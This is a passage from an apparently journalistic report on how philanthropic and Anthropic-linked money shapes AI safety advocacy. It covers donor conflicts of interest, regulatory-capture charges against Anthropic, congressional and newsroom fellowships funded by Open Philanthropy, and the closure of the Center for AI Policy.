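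That is the counterweight argument again, with a government providing the money. Public money doesn't guarantee that a group represents the public, either. Montanaro notes that the Commission consults non-profits to make its decisions more legitimate but doesn't require them to prove that they represent the people they speak for. Public funding would also be harder to use in the United States, where federal rules generally forbid groups to lobby with federal grants.

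Most of these methods would be too slow for a bill that Congress might vote on next spring. That is a better excuse for a researcher who became rich this year than for the foundations that have funded AI work since 2015. Those foundations have had more than a decade, which is long enough to start a membership organisation and hand it over to its members.

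## Do the funders stand to gain from the rules they pay to promote?

Some funders could gain. Two of the biggest donors to AI safety invested early in Anthropic, which new rules would cover, and Anthropic has given $40 million to a group that campaigns for such rules. Critics say the lobbying is a way to protect the company from competitors.

State AI laws are weak support for the charge that funders gain from the rules they promote, because most of the laws' burden falls on Anthropic and a few companies like it. Export controls on chips support the charge better. Donors who will never keep any of the profit also have a conflict of interest if their giving depends on AI shares, because a law that hurts AI companies leaves them with less to give.

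### A grant, a board seat and a shared house

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the grant was not an investment and brought no shares. It did give Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, a seat on OpenAI's board, where he would help oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on the work it would fund.

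It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). That year the Amodeis and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, has said that he had a financial interest in both companies through her. He now works at Anthropic. So for several years a leader of the largest funder of AI safety was married to the president of a company that the funder's grantees might want to regulate. A tie of this kind would disqualify a judge, though it doesn't show that any grant was meant to help Anthropic.

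Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, later invested $500 million in the company.

Moskovitz was also a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. He and Cari Tuna moved his shares in the company to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, according to a New York Times report quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit, so outsiders can't tell who decides when to sell the shares or whether the proceeds will pay for AI advocacy.

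Tallinn kept a stake in Anthropic. The Estonian business newspaper Äripäev estimated his assets at more than €10 billion this year, most of them in the company. It forecast that the total could reach €25 billion to €30 billion next year, assuming Anthropic would be worth almost $2 trillion.

FTX went bankrupt in 2022, and its administrators raised $884 million by selling Anthropic shares to repay customers.

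### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million gift to Public First Action in February. It presented the gift as a counterweight, saying that vast resources had gone to political organisations that opposed AI safeguards and that few organised efforts existed on the other side. It said the policies it wanted were not for its own benefit, since they meant "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less".

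Accounts differ on what Anthropic's $20 million donation could pay for. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described it as money to back candidates. Anthropic's February announcement mentioned public education and policy but didn't mention a ban on election spending. In the spring, Transformer described a ban that covered only federal elections. When Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million in July, it said neither donation could be used to help or hurt candidates at any level of government.

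The difference matters for state elections such as the Tennessee governor's race, in which Public First Action was backing Marsha Blackburn in February. A ban covering only federal elections would have let the group use Anthropic's money to help her, but the broader ban would not.

Either way, the campaigns became linked to Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) described $450,000 of spending on Alex Bores as coming from a committee backed by the company. Voters couldn't check how responsible Anthropic was for the campaigns, because Public First Action doesn't name its other donors.

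Anthropic's staff had separately donated $401,250 by March 2026 to campaigns supporting Bores and three other candidates, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the company, and another researcher, Peter Lofgren, gave to the Public First super PACs. These gifts are much smaller than the company's, but they can be spent on elections.

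### Forty billion dollars a year

Much larger sums may follow. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe added up the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees, and got about $370 billion. Giving away a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, rounded this to "$40-ish billion" in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He compared it to four or five Gates Foundations, though it would still be less than a tenth of American philanthropy.

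Very little of this would go to lobbying. Most donors will probably give to charities, which may lobby only within limits, and many donors care more about malaria or animals than about AI. But if a thousandth of the $37 billion went to direct advocacy on AI safety, that would be $37 million a year, nearly twice the $20 million the field was estimated to receive in 2025.

None of it is guaranteed. All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, but the company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, as Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The value of the founders' pledge has also changed enormously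 in less than a year:

| Date in 2026 | Basis for the estimate | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| February | Company worth $380 billion | $37.8 billion |
| October | Latest private share price | About $79 billion |
| 19 November | Stock market debut at $1.5 trillion | $112 billion |
| Late November | Company worth about $1 trillion | About $75 billion |

The last figure scales down the one above it in proportion to the fall in Anthropic's market value that Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. On that basis, the pledge's value fell by about $37 billion in under two weeks.

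The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If AI shares collapsed after a serious accident, the budget for investigating such accidents would shrink just when people most wanted investigations. This is more a forecast than a description of the present, because Coefficient Giving still relies mainly on a fortune from Facebook. But the funder invites outside donors who can give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, and newly rich AI employees are obvious candidates.

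Dependence on AI shares also gives unselfish donors a reason to be lenient with AI companies. Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion of shares in an AI company and plans to spend it all on good causes. If a strict safety law cut the share price by 10 per cent, the foundation would have $1 billion less to spend on causes such as malaria nets or safety research. The staff would lose no money themselves, but they would know that supporting the law might leave them with less to give.

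### Bootleggers and Baptists

In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture over AI rules. Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve the regulated companies, or some of them, at the public's expense. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. According to 404 Media, he also accused the company of using Democratic states to bring in "Woke AI". Sacks, a venture capitalist, had financial interests of his own and needed an ethics waiver to keep some of his AI investments while in government.

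*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, describes how such a strategy could work. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers could support it quietly without needing to meet the Baptists.

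The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists model to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are company heads who would make more money if regulation shielded them from start-ups and free software. He added that anyone paid to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger too. By that definition anyone with a salary from an advocacy group is a bootlegger, which makes the category nearly useless. Union officials are also paid to argue for their side, and that doesn't show that the union is wrong about wages.

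Yandle's model has the narrower, more testable implication that if a company is a bootlegger, the rules it supports should hurt its competitors more than they hurt the company.

The texts of the bills are better evidence on this question than the size of Anthropic's gifts, which can't settle it. The company is worth around $1 trillion, so a rule that raised its value by 0.004% would repay the whole $40 million, but a company that sincerely wanted to be regulated could afford the gifts just as easily.

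### Who would pay

These are the main measures that philanthropically funded groups have supported, with the companies' positions:

| Measure | Who bears the main cost | Companies in favour | Companies against or seeking changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Elon Musk of xAI; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
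| SB 53, California (2025) | Developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million | Anthropic | OpenAI asked for changes; business groups opposed it |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Much the same companies as SB 53 | OpenAI and Anthropic, once it resembled SB 53 | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Export controls on AI chips | Chip makers and their customers in China | Anthropic | Nvidia |

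The two state laws largely spare small companies. SB 53 applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which costs tens of millions of dollars or more. Those with revenue of $500 million or less have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model and reporting serious incidents. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model has none of these duties. The text of SB 53 therefore gives little support to Sacks's claim that such laws damage start-ups, although a start-up could reasonably worry about other state laws.

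A company just above the $500 million revenue threshold has more reason to complain. Suppose that full compliance costs $5 million a year regardless of a developer's size. That would be 0.8 per cent of revenue for a developer with $600 million, but less than 0.01 per cent for one with $60 billion. The larger developer would therefore gain a small advantage over the mid-sized one. But very few companies are just above the threshold, and $5 million is small compared with what they spend on training their models.

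Anthropic does benefit from SB 53 in another way, because it published a safety policy before the law required one and its competitors had more to change. A company that spends money on safety also benefits commercially when its competitors have to do the same. The law can still serve the public as well as Anthropic, since one of the standard reasons for regulating an industry is that careful companies otherwise lose business to careless ones.

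Anthropic's behaviour on other bills doesn't look much like an attempt to burden small competitors. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, criticised an earlier version of the RAISE Act partly because he thought its fines could threaten smaller companies. Anthropic also sought changes to SB 1047, including the removal of provisions that would have let the state act against a developer before any harm occurred.

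That request points to a different kind of capture, in which a company supports a mild rule to avoid a strict one. Under this version of the charge, Anthropic wants too little regulation, not too much as Sacks complains. Such a company could be expected to seek amendments that lower its own costs. But Anthropic also supported SB 53 when it could have joined the trade groups opposing the bill, and in July it said transparency was no longer enough. It now wants independent evaluation of dangerous models, civil penalties, and eventually a way for governments to block a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe.

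These proposals would cost Anthropic much more than SB 53 does. They might also be a bigger barrier to a new competitor, which would have to pass the same tests with less money and no experience with regulators. Anthropic said in February that transparency rules should apply only to companies with the most powerful models. Lawmakers could test its sincerity by seeing whether it accepts a threshold for the stricter rules that exempts its smaller competitors but not Anthropic.

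Chip controls fit Yandle's model best. Nvidia loses sales in China, Chinese developers have fewer chips to train competing models, and Anthropic loses almost nothing. Anthropic also wants the government to curb "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains a model on a better model's answers. Curbing them would protect Anthropic's product from imitation. Non-profits such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund are the Baptists in this coalition. They support chip controls for national security reasons whose merits don't depend on Anthropic. Lawmakers should still give less weight to a company's support for a rule that mostly hurts others.

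### Does money change what non-profits say?

Even if the bills are sound, donors could influence which bills a group supports and which companies it criticises. The best evidence is about ordinary corporate philanthropy and comes from two studies by the economist Marianne Bertrand and several colleagues.

The first, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), looked at the foundations of large American corporations. A company may give to a charity simply because it likes the charity, so the paper used changes in congressional committee seats, which alter the political value of a gift but not the charity itself. When a representative joined a committee that mattered to a company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that representative's district. When a representative left Congress, gifts to the district fell for a time. Donations from the companies' political action committees followed the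 same pattern. The paper estimates that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That is about two and a half times what the companies' political action committees gave each year, and equal to 35 per cent of the companies' spending on federal lobbying.

In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand and colleagues matched grants from corporate foundations with public comments on federal regulations between 2003 and 2016. Soon after a company gave to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other non-profits' comments did. The agency's discussion of a final rule more closely resembled the company's comments when the company's recent grantees had also commented on the rule.

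The researchers compared the same company and non-profit with and without a recent grant, so a long-standing shared interest doesn't explain the first result. A new shared interest might explain it if both became worried about the same regulation in the same year and the company paid for work the non-profit already wanted to do. The third result measures what regulators wrote, which is not the same as what they required.

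Unlike these corporate foundations, Coefficient Giving picks AI policy groups for their work on AI policy. It also usually publishes its grants, whereas the researchers worried about ties that regulators might not know about. A funder that chooses groups that already agree with it still decides who gets heard, but it doesn't require anyone to change their mind.

Anthropic's corporate giving is more like what Bertrand and colleagues studied. The company is spending $150 million to place 1,000 fellows trained to use its chatbot in non-profits around the country (Fortune, 2026). It has also set aside 5 per cent of its shares for a Public Benefit Fund, which could be worth about $80 billion, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*. A food bank with a free Anthropic fellow has no obvious reason to write to a regulator about AI. If many such groups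 began to do so, and their comments resembled Anthropic's, that would match the pattern in *Hall of Mirrors*.

Direct evidence about AI safety groups is mixed and mostly anecdotal. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, and has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving might equally have refused because it disagreed with her aims or methods. Crozier (2026) makes a broader version of the charge in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. But Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which has criticised Public First Action for hiding its donors. Nolan reports that prominent people in AI safety broke with Anthropic in the months before its stock market debut. He quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying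 that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed".

So funding linked to Anthropic hasn't stopped groups in the field from criticising the company. But most of its employees' donations haven't arrived yet, and groups may find it harder to criticise the company once its staff are their donors.

### The donors' replies

Tallinn has often had to explain why someone who fears AI invests in it. On 5 December, *Suosnivač Skypea i ulagač u AI* (Koprek, 2026) reported Tallinn's warning that humanity could die out within the next few years. He describes his policy roughly as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that Anthropic would have found other investors, because well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. He also says that he gives more when he is richer, and that his giving is most needed if AI advances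 quickly, which is also when AI shares should do best.

The first point is fairly strong. If a venture capital firm had bought Tallinn's shares instead, Anthropic would have had about the same money and the profits would probably have gone elsewhere. The point is weaker on reputation, because an investment from someone known for worrying about AI might have reassured safety researchers considering joining. Tallinn accepts that this is plausible. He also accepts that the shares were hard to sell, so the proceeds might have come too late if AI had advanced very quickly.

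Wei Dai, a computer engineer and early thinker on digital money, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans, and he worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn's three points defend his decision to invest, but they don't resolve the worry about bias, since an investment made for good reasons can still bias the investor.

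However, both of Anthropic's best-known philanthropic backers have supported measures that would probably hurt it. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed its 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Moskovitz told The New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. Investors value Anthropic at around $1 trillion because they expect it to grow very fast, so a slowdown would almost certainly lower its share price. A slowdown could also preserve Anthropic's lead over smaller competitors, but it seems unlikely that someone trying to make money would choose this approach.

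Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He pointed to interests it shares with the OpenAI Foundation, which hired one of his colleagues. Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from sources other than Anthropic, which supports his claim. But Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new giving. The claim would be much harder to defend if Anthropic's staff came to supply half of Coefficient Giving's budget.

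### When a donor goes bankrupt

Technology billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried earlier funded lobbying on pandemic prevention, another neglected cause. His brother Gabe ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a group that pressed Congress to spend $30 billion on it. A super PAC that Bankman-Fried financed also spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in Oregon who had worked on pandemic and AI policy. Flynn lost the Democratic primary in May 2022.

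FTX had little to gain from vaccine research, so lobbying for it was a good example of lobbying for a diffuse interest. But Bankman-Fried was also lobbying Congress over how to regulate cryptocurrency exchanges, and lawmakers are more receptive to a generous donor with a public-spirited cause. Nobody has shown that the pandemic money helped him on cryptocurrency, but this is hard to rule out because the two campaigns overlapped and targeted some of the same people.

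FTX collapsed that November, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Prosecutors said he had used customers' money for more than $100 million in political donations. Guarding Against Pandemics suddenly lost its main funder, and charities that had relied on promises from his foundation had to find other money or close projects. Some had to return grants.

Anthropic sells a real product, so a fall in its shares wouldn't force charities to return past gifts. But many groups rely on a single asset, as they did with FTX. The $30 billion request was just as sensible after FTX failed, but hardly anyone was left to pay for the lobbying.

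### OpenAI asks who is paying

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. They included Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project, a small watchdog group. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, and it said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics.

The suspicion had some basis. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and one of its funders, the Future of Life Institute, had taken money from Musk. But Encode said Musk didn't fund it, and the subpoenas covered much more than Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said a sheriff's deputy came to his house with a demand for private messages about SB 53, a bill his group was sponsoring at the time. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said being subpoenaed had made it hard for the group to buy insurance. Joshua Achiam, a senior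 employee at OpenAI, said publicly that the company's conduct didn't "seem great".

People who lobby for transparency should expect questions about who funds them. But a company with a large legal department can use those questions to make criticism expensive, and a group with three employees can't easily do the same. Groups that publish a list of their main funders can defend themselves most easily, because their opponents have less to demand. Such a list wouldn't have shielded Encode from demands for its messages about SB 53, which had nothing to do with its funding.

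### Selling, standing aside and saying no

Donors who want to avoid a conflict of interest can sell their shares. Giving them to a non-profit, as Moskovitz and Tuna did, removes the personal profit, but the non-profit then has an interest in the share price until it sells. Selling all the shares ends that interest but can be very costly. Anyone who sold early missed most of Anthropic's growth, which could have funded grants. Now that the shares trade publicly, donors could compromise by announcing a fixed schedule of sales. They would still lose a little if a new law cut the price halfway through, but the conflict would shrink with each sale.

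Open Philanthropy's 2017 disclosure was unusually frank about Karnofsky's ties, but it didn't remove him from the partnership they affected. Recusal, which means leaving a decision to people who have no stake in it, works well when one member of staff has a spouse at an AI company, but not when the whole organisation has the conflict, because everyone who could take over the decision depends on the same donors.

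Grantees can also refuse the money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes nothing from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses donations from the leading AI companies and their employees. Epoch AI accepts money from the companies. When Transformer asked in March, the Center for AI Safety and two research groups, FAR AI and MIRI, had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees.

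Employee donations are the main gap in conflict-of-interest rules. Anthropic's safety policy requires that outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has noted that its employees could become a major source of donations to groups that might do the reviews. A reviewer could own no Anthropic shares and still depend on donations from employees who do. Employees may also give through donor-advised funds, which can pass on a grant without naming the donor, so a group with a strict policy against such gifts might accept one unknowingly.

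Refusing AI money has a drawback for the field as well as for the group. If the most careful organisations turn it down and the others accept it, the others will grow faster. A group could avoid some of this by accepting gifts from AI employees but capping their total at, say, a fifth of its budget, so that it could survive losing all of them in one year. Open Philanthropy raised a similar concern in 2017, when it said it did not want to supply too much of any one group's income because the group might end up accountable mainly to its funder.

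Lobbying groups need stricter rules than research groups because readers can check a study's data but can't sit in on a meeting with a senator. A lobbying group could start by publishing, before it campaigns for a bill, what share of its money comes from people with a stake in the companies the bill covers and which of those companies it thinks would gain. Legislators could then ask follow-up questions, and opponents would have less to uncover by subpoena.

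## Do a few funders decide which AI concerns are heard?

A few funders largely decide which concerns about catastrophic AI risk are heard, because one funder is much bigger than the rest. Groups that work on bias, jobs or children's safety can turn to other funders, such as Omidyar Network, so nobody decides for the whole pro-regulation side. A funder can have this influence just by choosing which experts, reporters and lobbyists get a salary, even if it owns no shares in an AI company and doesn't tell anyone what to say.

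### How concentrated is the money?

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving wrote that it and Good Ventures, its largest funder, accounted for "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety. It gave no percentage, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. It put philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety got in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. Coefficient Giving's $168 million of commitments in 2024 would be 22 to 37 per cent of that. The true share could be higher, because the $168 million leaves out some of its policy grants.

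Coefficient Giving's staff recommend grants, but Good Ventures sometimes declines ones that the staff consider outstanding. For example, the staff say that some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures". This gap is a problem for advocates of AI regulation, who need Republican votes in the Senate.

The staff can offer these opportunities to other donors. They say the opportunities they recommend to outsiders are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI grants, the least valuable ones it still makes. The organisation giving this figure is trying to attract donors, and it cites Good Ventures' refusals as only one of the reasons for the difference. But if the estimate is even roughly right, some of the best projects in the field are waiting for money because of one couple's preferences.

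Many of Coefficient Giving's main grantees also want most of their money to come from elsewhere. A policy group with one dominant donor is easy to dismiss as that donor's mouthpiece, and it may have to close if the donor loses interest.

### Horizon's fellows

Congress has few AI specialists of its own, so a donor who supplies some can have a great deal of influence. Irwin (2026) reported in Transformer that, as late as October 2026, no member of the House appeared to employ anyone to work only on AI. In most offices, an aide covers AI along with other subjects.

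The Horizon Institute for Public Service gives people with technical backgrounds about ten weeks of training, helps them find a host in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank, and then pays them for a year or two. It began as a project of Open Philanthropy, which recommended $2,869,940 in January 2022 for the first class. Open Philanthropy listed 15 fellows, all working on AI or biosecurity, so the grant was about $190,000 per fellow. Horizon then became a separate charity, and Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023.

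In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Three senators were helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, prepare AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI. Critics told Politico that the network behind the fellows was pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks. They feared this would distract Congress from more immediate rules for technology companies, which might cover subjects such as bias, privacy and jobs.

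Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected for a different reason. He said the AI industry was putting its own staff into Congress, where they might write the rules for AI, and he called this a conflict of interest. "Industry" was a loose description, since Horizon's main funder was a philanthropist with a stake in Anthropic, and Horizon says it takes no corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). But Stretton's point applies even if the funder isn't a company, because an office that lets an outsider pay its staff has some reason to keep the outsider happy.

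Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said he had run the project independently of Open Philanthropy from the start, and that fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. Horizon takes no policy positions and turns down donors who appear to want a specific policy outcome. He added that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of those companies. One fellow had worked on auditing AI tools for equity, and another had helped run the government's free Covid test programme.

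Later reporting supports parts of both accounts. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and noted that some fellows had published essays against heavy regulation. It also found two fellows who had worked on export controls, a policy popular with effective altruists. After hosting a fellow, Senator Jim Banks introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, but his office didn't say whether the fellow had worked on it. Plenty of Republicans worried about China would have supported such a bill anyway.

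Zwetsloot's rules prevent donors from giving fellows instructions, but donors still choose the subject. A funder that pays for 15 specialists in AI and biosecurity and none in housing discrimination changes which subjects Congress knows about. Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as free labour predicts that a host office will do more work on AI, even if the fellow has no agenda. The main difference from lobbying is that a fellow works for the legislator, who can assign other work or ignore the fellow's advice.

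Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) shows how a funder can affect policy more slowly. Open Philanthropy gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Jason Matheny, its founding director, joined the Biden White House in 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan, also from CSET, who became one of the main architects of the controls on chip exports to China. According to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained, Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan says he answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. If Open Philanthropy influenced the chip rules, it probably did so earlier, by funding the center where the White House later found AI experts.

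### What has changed since 2023

Senator Ted Cruz took up the complaint in a July 2024 letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He noted that federal agencies had completed a long list of AI tasks after hiring only 150 people for AI jobs, and asked whether outside fellows had done the work. He also mentioned more ordinary explanations, such as giving existing staff extra duties. But he made a fair point about secrecy, since agencies don't have to report fellows' temporary assignments to the government's personnel office.

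The fellowship continued despite the criticism and has since widened its range. In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000. Horizon's 2026 call for applicants, posted by Rutgers, lists salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000 and is open to senior candidates. Past hosts include the White House, the Department of War, Cruz's committee and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

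Horizon's funding has become harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page drawn from tax filings, lists $7.5 million in 2024 from National Philanthropic Trust, with the stated purpose of "health", and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, so the filings don't show whose money it was.

Horizon also funds other organisations that run fellowships, including TechCongress, which received $240,000 according to Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that the organisation has placed 130 fellows in Congress, and that 30 of them went on to full-time jobs there, with five more following in 2025. Its fellows have worked on cybersecurity and data privacy, so at least some of the donated expertise goes to the more immediate problems that Politico's critics had in mind.

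Zwetsloot himself said that fellowships are not a long-term solution and that government needs this expertise in-house. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is recruiting his own aide to work only on AI. If many other members did the same, donor-funded fellows would matter less.

### Reporters on a donor's payroll

Lawmakers also learn about AI from the news, and some of the same funders pay for some of that coverage. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, pays early-career reporters to work as fellows in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, Time and The Verge. It had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1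 million.

A Tarbell fellow wrote the NBC News report on OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics. The Future of Life Institute, one of those critics, partly funded the reporter's salary. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that NBC disclosed this only after OpenAI complained privately. OpenAI objected to the funding, not to the report's accuracy, but the complaint was still justified because readers would have wanted to know who paid for the reporting.

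Tarbell says it has a strict firewall between its funding and its fellows' work and never directs coverage. Coefficient Giving says it has no say in coverage either. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company told Tani that the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows. He found no example of a donor influencing a story.

As with Horizon, donors can affect which topics the fellows cover without affecting what they say about them. The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. But its examples are mostly everyday harms, such as deepfakes, cheating, biased models, data centres' energy use and chatbots that might encourage eating disorders, so the review is poor evidence that the donors are buying attention for catastrophic risk at the expense of other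 concerns. It also didn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who may write just as many worrying stories about AI.

The money probably has more effect on how much AI coverage there is. NBC announced large layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived. A newsroom that is cutting staff will find it hard to refuse a free reporter, and few donors fund reporters to cover county courts. Tani thinks editors should be more hesitant. His own outlet, Semafor, took a Tarbell fellow but ended the arrangement within weeks, before publishing any of the fellow's work. An expert on the ethics of non-profit media declined to give him a view because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

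### Why the Center for AI Policy ran out of money

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was blunter than most of the groups that big funders support. It told congressional staff that AI could cause a catastrophe, and it drafted a bill that would require advanced AI to be licensed and evaluated by independent auditors. When it closed in 2025, some people in the field suspected that funders preferred gentler advocates.

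The former employee who wrote about the closure at first had a similar suspicion but partly gave it up. CAIP had hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise, and couldn't agree on a direction. Two members of the founding team left early. Several people who knew the funding world told the former employee that these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy.

Most of what is known about funders' reasons comes from the same account. One reason was that a weak group might use up the little time congressional staff have for AI safety, leaving less for better groups. The former employee doubted this, and pointed out that Representative Bill Foster had attended other AI safety events after speaking at one of CAIP's. This is weak evidence, because Foster is a physicist and may have been interested anyway. The other reason was that funders feared making AI safety partisan, which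 is a reasonable ground for holding a lobbying group to a higher standard than a research group.

But the bar may also be high because of who sets it. By the former employee's count, the major funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. More than ten fellowships trained AI safety researchers, while none trained AI safety lobbyists. Some funders, such as Founders Pledge, don't support 501(c)(4) groups. These obstacles would hurt mild and blunt lobbying groups equally.

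The obvious comparison is with Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which works on a wider range of AI issues and received $3 million from Open Philanthropy. This could mean that funders penalise bluntness, or equally that they trusted an organisation led by a former congressman, but two groups are too few to tell which.

Tallinn's fund had backed CAIP several times, so one large funder was willing to pay for blunt advocacy. After CAIP closed, others continued to make its case to Congress. By 2026 registered lobbyists were warning Congress about uncontrolled superintelligence, and Moran had co-sponsored a Kill Switch Act, which according to Irwin would require leading companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. Funders may have delayed such proposals by letting CAIP close, but they didn't keep them out of Congress.

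### One strategy or several

Leicht worries more about how few groups there are than about the loss of any one of them. He writes that when Anthropic wanted to fund a political champion, only a few established 501(c)(4)s had credible operatives in charge. Groups that get money early build connections and a record, which bring in more money. They also take on commitments, such as the alliance with unions and child-safety campaigners that made the Trahan-Obernolte draft hard for them to accept.

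Leicht thinks this leaves the movement exposed in three ways. Its strategy of passing state laws first could fail, voters or lawmakers could reject its left-of-centre coalition, and opponents could turn "AI safety" into an insult. The last is easier when the cause consists of a few similar organisations, because opponents can attack them all at once. The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism, which began after his essay appeared, fits this prediction well.

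More groups wouldn't solve the problem if they all had the same donors. The Washington Examiner's articles on Horizon and Tarbell both trace the money back to Open Philanthropy, and the paper could have written the same kind of article about a third grantee. Leicht wants the new groups to really disagree, and even to fight each other over bills. He thinks nobody yet knows the best safety policy, so a united movement could get its law through Congress and then find that the law doesn't work.

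Leicht also sets out the case for concentrating effort. On this view, Democrats will lead on technology regulation, and no Democrat can win against unions, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion together, so donors should put everything into the one strategy that could work. The case is stronger now than when he wrote, because Democrats have won both chambers of Congress. A united alliance can also promise legislators support that ten quarrelling groups can't.

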